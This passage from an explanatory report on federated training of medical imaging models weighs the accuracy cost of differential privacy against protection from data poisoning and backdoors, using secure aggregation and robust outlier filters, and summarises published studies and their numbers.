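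Neither measure directly shows which patients' disease the model misses. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* cites earlier work in which chest X-ray classifiers missed disease more often in female, young, Black and low-income patients. A model can have high overall accuracy for a group because most of its members are healthy, yet miss many of those who are ill. Hospitals should therefore compare missed cases across groups before they release a private model, using the threshold they intend to use for diagnosis.

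### Six more missed cases per 1,000 patients

The Aachen study also reports sensitivity, the share of ill patients the model detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. For infiltrates in the right lung, a sign of pneumonia, AUC fell from 93 to 91 at ε = 7.89, while sensitivity fell from 86% to 81% and specificity from 85% to 83%. At ε = 1.06, sensitivity was 81% and specificity was 80%.

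For 1,000 patients, this means:

| | No privacy | ε = 7.89 | ε = 1.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with infiltrates | 122 | 122 | 122 |
| Missed | 17 | 23 | 23 |
| False alarms | 132 | 149 | 176 |

The calculation makes three assumptions:

- Each patient has one radiograph.
- Infiltrates are as common as in the Aachen test images, at 12.2%.
- Each model uses the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, which the researchers chose separately for every model.

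Each sensitivity has a margin of error of about two points, so the true number of extra misses could easily be three or nine instead of six.

A hospital that considers a missed pneumonia worse than a false alarm can lower the private model's threshold to detect the six additional patients it misses, but will then have more than 149 false alarms to check. The number of additional misses also depends on prevalence. The same loss of sensitivity would mean ten more missed cases per 1,000 patients if 20% had infiltrates, as the running example assumes for pneumonia, and one more if 2% did.

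These misses affect ordinary patients even if no one attacks the model, whereas a backdoor affects only patients whose radiographs carry the trigger. A group that adopts differential privacy only as a precaution against poisoning is therefore accepting a fairly certain harm to patients to reduce the risk from an attack that may never happen.

### What reduces the loss

The best remedy in these studies is pretraining on similar images, which leaves the model less to learn from the protected ones. In 2026, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared five starting points on five datasets from four countries. At ε = 1, models starting from random values averaged an AUC of 52, barely better than guessing. Those pretrained on ImageNet, a labelled collection of everyday photographs, averaged 67. Models starting from DINOv3, which was trained on 1.7 billion unlabelled web images, averaged 73, and those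 pretrained on labelled chest radiographs averaged 82. Without differential privacy, these three pretrained groups differed by less than three points.

Hospitals may hesitate to use a model pretrained on radiographs, because those images also come from patients, whom the new privacy budget doesn't cover. The researchers therefore tried using DP-SGD for pretraining too. These models averaged 77 at ε = 1, five points lower than with ordinary pretraining but better than any model pretrained on photographs. A pretrained model can also contain a backdoor, as with the shared model in SafeNet, so its source matters.

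More data helps because each image then has less effect on the model. If the hospitals had a million radiographs instead of 100,000 and kept the same batch size, noise and number of steps, each image would be a tenth as likely to enter a batch, and ε would fall by roughly a factor of ten. They could instead keep ε the same and reduce the noise.

Pretraining can partly make up for a shortage of training data. The smallest of the five datasets had 12,000 training radiographs. At ε = 1, models pretrained on photographs lost 29 points on this dataset, compared with 13 to 17 on the larger ones. Models pretrained on radiographs lost only 4 points on it. This is encouraging for small hospitals and device makers because, as Ziller and colleagues note, most medical AI approved in the United States was trained on fewer than 1,000 samples.

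Larger batches help most when the noise multiplier is small. Under the Gaussian approximation of Dong, Roth and Su, a program that doubles its batch size at a noise multiplier of 0.5 has to raise the multiplier only to about 0.6 to keep the same privacy over the same number of steps. The signal doubles, while the noise grows by about a fifth. If the multiplier starts at 2, it has to rise to about 3.8, which cancels nearly all of the gain. Larger batches also need more computing, and private training already took about ten times as long as ordinary training in the Aachen study.

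### Why a budget of 8 can protect images but not the model

Ziller and colleagues tested how well different privacy budgets stop three kinds of attacker from reconstructing training images. The strongest already has the target image and only needs to confirm that it matches. The second doesn't have the image but has a perfect reconstruction program, and only has to judge whether its output is the real image. The third, which they consider realistic, can tamper with the model's design but knows only details such as the size of the images.

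For RadImageNet at ε = 8, the mathematical limit on success was 0.04% for the strongest attacker and 0.01% for the second. The realistic attack never succeeded at that setting, or even at ε = 10¹², where the formal guarantee is meaningless and the model lost only one point. It succeeded every time without noise or clipping. The researchers conclude that not using differential privacy at all is "negligent".

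A little noise works well here because the attacker has to recover a whole image from a gradient, and small errors ruin the reconstruction. Membership inference is easier because the attacker only has to determine whether a patient's record was in the training data. Knolle and colleagues found that preventing it takes stronger protection than earlier work had suggested, so a privacy budget that prevents reconstruction may still leave some patients identifiable. The reconstruction result also depends on the attacks available today. A better attack could do more damage at ε = 10¹², while at ε = 8 the mathematical guarantee limits the damage any attack can do.

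A poisoner can succeed without recovering any data, as long as some of the 250 marked radiographs' combined effect on the model survives the noise. At ε = 8, the bound on poisoning is useless even for a single record, because it allows the chance of a missed pneumonia to rise by a factor of about 3,000. The budget of 0.0028 calculated earlier for 250 records is 100 times stricter than the strictest budget in the Aachen study, at which the model lost 6.6 points of AUC.

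The noise weakened a backdoor at ε = 2 in Razmi and colleagues' experiment with everyday photographs, and it may still do so at ε = 8. None of the clinical studies in the table tested this, so the hospitals would have to plant a trigger in their own training data and measure the effect.

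## Using secure aggregation, outlier filters and noise together

Secure aggregation hides the updates but doesn't stop poisoned ones. An outlier filter limits poisoning, but it has to compare the updates to do so. Noise could protect patients during that comparison, so a group of hospitals might reasonably want all three. However, noise weakens the filter, and filtering can increase the amount of noise needed for privacy.

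### Noise gives a bad update more room

Suppose again that five hospitals send the values 3, 5, 6, 9 and 40, and that the 40 is corrupt. The median of the four honest values is 5.5, and the 40 raises it only to 6. Now the honest hospitals add the random numbers −17, 14, −19 and 22 to protect their patients, so they send −14, 19, −13 and 31. Their average is still 5.75, because the noise happens to add up to zero. But their median is now 3, and the 40 raises it to 19. The attacker therefore moves the median by 16 instead of 0.5, and the 40 no longer stands out because an honest hospital sent 31.

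Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, worked out how much noise a filter can tolerate. They assume that each hospital sends one noisy gradient per step to a curious server. Many filters come with a guarantee that holds if the honest gradients don't spread too far compared with their average length:

√(V + N) / ‖g‖ ≤ k

Here g is the true gradient, V is the average squared distance of the honest gradients from g before any noise, and k is a number that depends on the filter. N is the average squared length of the noise:

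N = 8dC² ln(1.25/δ) / (ε²b²)

The model has d parameters, gradients have length at most C, and each hospital uses b images per step. The privacy budget, ε and δ, covers a single step.

The most tolerant filter they considered is minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the n − f gradients that lie closest together. Its k is (n − f)/(√8 f), where n is the number of hospitals and f is the number that may be corrupt. For 20 hospitals with one corrupt, k is 6.7. In the best case, all honest gradients are identical and have the full length C. With 10 million parameters, an ε of 1 per step and a δ of 1 in 100,000, each hospital then needs about 4,560 images per step.

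Each hospital in the running example has 5,000 images, barely more than the 4,560 required. The requirement doubles once the gradients shrink to half of C, as they do when the model improves, and the hospitals then have too few images. They also have too few to protect against five corrupt hospitals, which takes about 28,900 images per step. For Krum and the median, the required number grows with √(nd), which is about 14,000 here before any constants. Training only 10,000 parameters would reduce the 4,560 images to about 144.

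Guerraoui and colleagues tested the idea on a phishing-detection model with just 69 parameters, with five of 11 participants corrupt. With 50 records per step, training withstood either the noise or the attacks alone, but the two together clearly hurt it. With 500 records per step, it withstood both. They say the conflict may be hard to resolve in practice, but don't claim that resolving it is strictly impossible.

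The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a filter that violates it loses the guarantee but may still work. Better filters and proofs are therefore possible, and later research has produced some.

A simulation in *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* shows the effect on a larger scale, though it is weak evidence. Five of the 20 participants reversed and doubled their updates. The data were synthetic, with about 30% of the records in the rarer class. The F1 score measures how well the model finds that class, from 0 to 1.

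| Protection | Attack | Accuracy (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 84.1 | 0.722 |
| None | Yes | 67.7 | 0.030 |
| Noise | Yes | 66.3 | 0.024 |
| Trimmed mean | Yes | 76.7 | 0.393 |
| Noise and trimmed mean | Yes | 65.1 | 0.119 |

Adding noise to the trimmed mean removed most of its benefit. A model that always guessed the more common class would be right about 70% of the time, more often than the combined defence. The table has no row for noise without an attack, so readers can't tell how much of the loss comes from the noise itself and how much from the weakened filter. The stated privacy is also doubtful. The paper's formula gives an ε of about 9 for this run, but that assumes one participant in 20 takes part in each round. In fact every participant took part in every round, which raises ε to about 186.

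### A bound on privacy, robustness and accuracy

Two years later, some of the same researchers found that the conflict can be much milder. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, again assume a curious server, but protect each record over the whole of training. They prove that the error of any method that is both private and robust is at least of the order of

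d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) × 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) × G²

The error is the amount by which the honest hospitals' average loss exceeds its lowest possible value. The letters d, n, f and ε mean the same as before, except that ε now covers all the training steps. The letter m is the number of records per hospital. G measures how much the honest hospitals differ, and G² is an upper limit on the average squared distance between their gradients and the average honest gradient. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms.

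The table uses the running example's numbers, with G set to 1. The values are amounts of loss on an arbitrary scale, not accuracy percentages.

| Source of error | Term | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy alone | d/(ε²nm²) | 0.02 | 2 |
| Privacy and robustness together | (f/n) × 1/(ε²m²) | 0.000000002 | 0.0000002 |
| Robustness alone | (f/n) × G² | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Combining the two adds extra error because the server can't identify which hospital is corrupt. Its result has to be close to the average of any 19 hospitals that might be the honest ones, so the result must respond to each hospital's data to some extent, and privacy limits that response. For a large model, this extra error is smaller than the error from privacy alone by a factor of d/f, which is ten million here.

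That holds only with the right filter. The researchers' own filter, SMEA, checks every possible group of n − f updates, measures each group's spread in the direction where it is widest, and averages the group for which that spread is smallest. Using the coordinate-wise median instead multiplies the middle term of the guarantee by d. The 0.000000002 then becomes 0.02, as large as the error from the noise alone, and with five corrupt hospitals it becomes 0.1. This is because the median lets an attacker exploit the small noise in all 10 million parameters at once.

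Allouah and colleagues warn that SMEA is slow, because the number of groups grows exponentially with f and their method of measuring the spread takes time proportional to d³. It would probably still be practical with 20 hospitals. The server would have to check only 20 groups if one hospital is corrupt and 15,504 if five are, and it can calculate each group's greatest spread from the dot products between its updates, without a table of 10 million by 10 million numbers.

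For 20 hospitals with 5,000 records each, the theorem's lower limit is proved only for privacy budgets (ε) up to about 0.0135, far stricter than those in the clinical studies. The guarantee for SMEA covers ε = 1 and has the same three terms, but it holds only when the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and a neural network's loss is not. The figures in the table can therefore indicate which terms matter most, but they don't predict how the pneumonia classifier would perform.

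The last term grows when honest hospitals differ and doesn't depend on privacy, so a children's hospital in the group makes robustness harder to achieve even if nobody adds noise.

### Noise that cancels

Secure aggregation can reduce the noise each hospital has to add. Without it, the server can read every update, so each hospital's own noise must be enough to protect its update, say with a standard deviation of S per parameter. The sum of 20 updates then has noise of √20 × S, or about 4.5 S. With secure aggregation, the server can read only the sum, so only the sum needs noise of S. Each hospital can then add about 0.22 S for the same protection. A corrupt hospital that adds no noise reduces the noise in the sum by only about 2.5%.

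Less noise also reduces how far a corrupt hospital can move the average without standing out. In the earlier example with 10,000 parameters, hospital 8 could move it by 5 S when the noise was S per parameter. With noise of 0.22 S, it can move it by only 1.1 S. But the server still can't run an outlier filter, because it sees only the sum of the hospitals' updates.

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) proposes a compromise called CafCor. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret seed and uses it to generate noise that one adds and the other subtracts, much like the masks in secure aggregation. Each hospital also adds a little independent noise. The shared noise is just large enough for differential privacy, whereas a mask makes an update look completely random. The server can therefore compare the noisy updates and filter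 out outliers, and most of the noise cancels when it averages the rest.

The filter, called CAF, finds the direction in which the updates spread most and repeatedly reduces the weight of those that lie furthest out. If it removes hospital 8, the noise that hospital 8 shared with the other 19 doesn't cancel and stays in the result. The more corrupt hospitals there are, the more noise can remain.

The guarantee protects a whole hospital's data. It holds if the server follows the protocol, even if it colludes with all the corrupt hospitals, as long as they make up less than half of the group. The table shows how the error caused by noise depends on the number of hospitals, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The last two columns give the value for 20 hospitals as a multiple of d/ε².

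| Method | Error from noise | One corrupt | Five corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise, curious server | d/(nε²) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Shared noise with a trimmed mean | fd/(nε²) | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Shared noise with CAF | (f + 1)d/(n²ε²) | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Trusted server, nobody corrupt | d/(n²ε²) | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

With one corrupt hospital, CafCor's error is a tenth of the error with independent noise and twice that of a trusted server. Using a trimmed mean would eliminate the advantage over independent noise. Even CafCor can't give 20 hospitals whole-hospital privacy for a model with 10 million parameters. At ε = 1, its error is 0.005 per parameter, or 50,000 in total, on a scale where the largest possible gradient has a length of 1.

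In the experiments, 100 participants trained a network of 431,080 parameters on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. When five were corrupt and none colluded with the server, accuracy was 83% on the digits and 72% on the clothing, the same as with a trusted server and no attack. Accuracy with independent noise barely exceeded 30%. When the corrupt participants also colluded with the server, accuracy on the digits fell by 8 points.

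The choice of filter also mattered in practice. In a separate test with a trusted server, some participants flipped their labels. Accuracy stayed at about 90% with CAF, but was just over 50% with the best of the trimmed mean, median and geometric median.

Allouah and colleagues conclude that "privacy and robustness can coexist without sacrificing utility", but these experiments don't show that much. The privacy budgets (ε) in the main comparison were between 26 and 40. An ε of 26.4 allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of about 290 billion, so the guarantee is very weak. The honest participants in that comparison also had similar data, whereas data differ between hospitals, and none of the four attacks planted a backdoor.

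According to Allouah and colleagues, a 2023 system by Gu and co-authors uses zero-knowledge proofs and secure aggregation to protect against corrupt participants and an untrusted server, but it needs a lot of computation, and its designers did not quantify the loss of accuracy.

### Filtering first and adding noise afterwards

If the hospitals trust the server, it can filter the exact updates and add noise only to the result, so the noise doesn't weaken the filter. But filtering can make the result more sensitive to a single honest hospital's update, and privacy then requires more noise.

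Krum can require much more noise than averaging because changing one hospital's update can make Krum select a different update. Given the values 3, 5, 6, 9 and 40, Krum picks 5. If the hospital that sent 3 had sent 9 instead, Krum would pick 9, changing the result by 4, while the average would change by only 1.2. In a group of 20 whose updates are at most S long, replacing one update can change the average by up to S/10. It can change Krum's result by up to 2S, so hiding the change would take 20 times as much noise as with averaging.

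In *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026) reduce this sensitivity by having the server blend each update with the previous published result before filtering, so a hospital's new data make up only part of what enters the filter. For bowl-shaped losses, the method's error is of the lowest possible order.

They also prove how much corrupt hospitals must add to the cost of whole-hospital privacy when the server is trusted. The error from noise grows at least in proportion to

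(1 + f/n) / (n − f)²

For 20 hospitals, one corrupt member raises this by 16% compared with none, and five slightly more than double it. The formula doesn't include the number of images per hospital, because in the worst case all of a hospital's images are copies of one image and collecting more wouldn't help. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) also combines clipping, momentum and a robust filter, and proves that training converges without assuming gradients have a maximum length.

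Researchers disagree about whether hospitals can trust a server. Xiang and colleagues say that in healthcare the server is a trusted intermediary with legal accountability. Allouah and colleagues argued in 2023 that trusting the server may not be realistic in healthcare and finance, where data need protection at every stage. A contract with a university computing centre seems achievable for 20 hospitals, but it wouldn't stop an intruder from breaking in and reading every update.

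Hospitals could also run the filter and add the noise inside an encrypted computation, so that no operator sees the updates. The encrypted filter would take about 17 minutes per round, by the earlier estimate for Lancelot, and the hospitals would still have to add as much noise as the filter's sensitivity requires.

### Why other theorems say that privacy and robustness help each other

Statisticians have proved results that seem to contradict the trade-off. According to *Privacy Induces Robustness* (Georgiev and Hopkins, 2022), a private method that almost never fails is automatically robust. This follows from the group bound described earlier. If a bad answer is extremely unlikely on clean data, a few corrupt records can't make it likely.

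*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) goes in the other direction and turns robust methods into private ones. The private method scores each possible answer by how many records someone would have to change for the robust method to return it. It then picks an answer at random, strongly favouring low scores. For the median of 3, 5, 6, 9 and 40, the answer 6 scores 0, and 40 scores 2 because two more values would have to be at least 40. Changing a few records can't make a far-off answer likely, so the result is both private and robust. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) extends the result from estimating an unknown quantity to describing the data themselves, such as their average.

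Robustness alone doesn't guarantee privacy. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons. Privacy has to hold for any data, whereas robustness makes sense only under assumptions about what clean data look like. Privacy also requires limiting the influence of ordinary records as well as outliers. The Krum example doesn't meet this second requirement, because changing an ordinary 3 to an ordinary 9 changes the result a great deal.

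These theorems are consistent with the trade-off because they assume a trusted curator who sees the exact records and adds randomness at the end. In the 2021 and 2023 papers, each hospital has to add noise before the server can filter anything. The statistical results also typically assume that honest records come from the same distribution, but records from a children's hospital and a general hospital don't.

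The group bound also weakens as the number of poisoned records grows. With ε = 1 and 250 poisoned records, it keeps the chance of failure below 1% only if the method fails on clean data with a probability of about 10⁻¹¹¹ or less. An estimate of an average can become extremely reliable with enough records, but a classifier that misses one pneumonia in ten fails far too often to meet this requirement.

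### Medical systems that combine protections

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Medical Imaging* (Haj Fares and Saad, 2024) describes an early example of a combined medical system. The researchers trained a network to classify blood cells in BloodMNIST, a public set of microscope images that they divided among simulated hospitals. They replaced batch normalisation and combined secure aggregation with noise, using an ε of 6.

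| Participants | No protection, accuracy (%) | Secure aggregation | Secure aggregation and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.76 | 98.11 | 97.78 |
| 20 | 97.77 | 97.01 | 96.89 |

Both protections together reduce performance by about one percentage point. Secure aggregation seems to reduce it more than the noise does, which is odd because secure aggregation should change the model only through rounding. Differences this small may be due to chance, and the table gives no margins of error. The paper also leaves unclear whether its privacy budget covers a single image or a whole hospital. Each hospital adds enough noise to protect itself alone, although secure aggregation would allow each to add less. In the same comparison, the performance of an older system called PriMIA fell from 90% to 85% with both protections.

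*A federated multimodal deep learning framework for brain tumor classification using MRI* has a more useful design, with four settings: no protection, noise alone, secure aggregation alone, and both together. It reports little loss of accuracy with both. Comparing the four settings can separate the effect of each privacy mechanism from the effect of combining them, but none of the settings includes an outlier filter.

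Raggio and colleagues tested secure aggregation and the median separately on real scans but did not investigate differential privacy. They expected it to be particularly difficult for synthetic CT scans, because errors in the density values directly affect the radiation dose calculation.

The table compares the studies on the points that matter for the running example. CafCor comes closest to combining all three ideas, though it isn't a medical system.

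| Study | Data | Secure aggregation | ε | What the filter sees | Poisoning tested | Protections used together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haj Fares and Saad | Public blood-cell images | Yes | 6 | No filter | None | Secure aggregation and noise |
| Raggio and colleagues | Scans of 102 patients | Yes | No noise | Exact updates | Scans blended with noise | None |
| Rajabi and Toorani | 2,717 hospital EEGs | Yes | No noise | No filter | None | Only one tested |
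| *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* | Synthetic | No | About 9, or 186 | Noisy updates | Reversed updates | Noise and filter |
| Allouah and colleagues (CafCor) | Digits and clothing | Cancelling noise instead | 26–40 in the main test | Noisy updates | Four attacks, no backdoor | Noise and filter |

No single one of these studies used patient data, stated a meaningful privacy budget, hid the updates from the server, and tested a backdoor with all the protections switched on. The two that used clinical recordings or scans added no noise, and the two that combined noise with a filter used no medical data. The results therefore don't show how accurate a fully protected pneumonia classifier would be, or whether it would resist the 250 marked radiographs.

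A proper test would train the same model with every combination of the three protections, with and without the trigger. That makes 16 settings, each needing several runs to separate real differences from chance. The number of runs may explain why researchers tend to test one or two protections at a time.

### Hospital networks in practice

Hospitals have trained models together outside simulations. *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer* describes a project on heart CT scans in which each hospital first needed ethical approval. The hospitals named their scan series differently and recorded different fields of view, so staff had to prepare the data separately at each site. Each hospital bought the same type of computer, but local rules required different installations and network settings. Depending on those rules, the hospitals replaced patients' names with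 codes or anonymised the scans completely.

Removing names doesn't make the updates safe, but the mechanisms discussed here would give every hospital more to set up, including keys for each partner, a common clipping length and a shared privacy budget. A mistake at one site, such as hospital 8's software failing to add noise, could weaken the protection without interrupting training or making the model visibly worse.

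It is unclear how many operating hospital networks combine these protections. Few of the ready-made platforms that Chen and colleagues compared list any protection against poisoning, so a hospital considering joining a network should ask which protections are switched on and with what settings.
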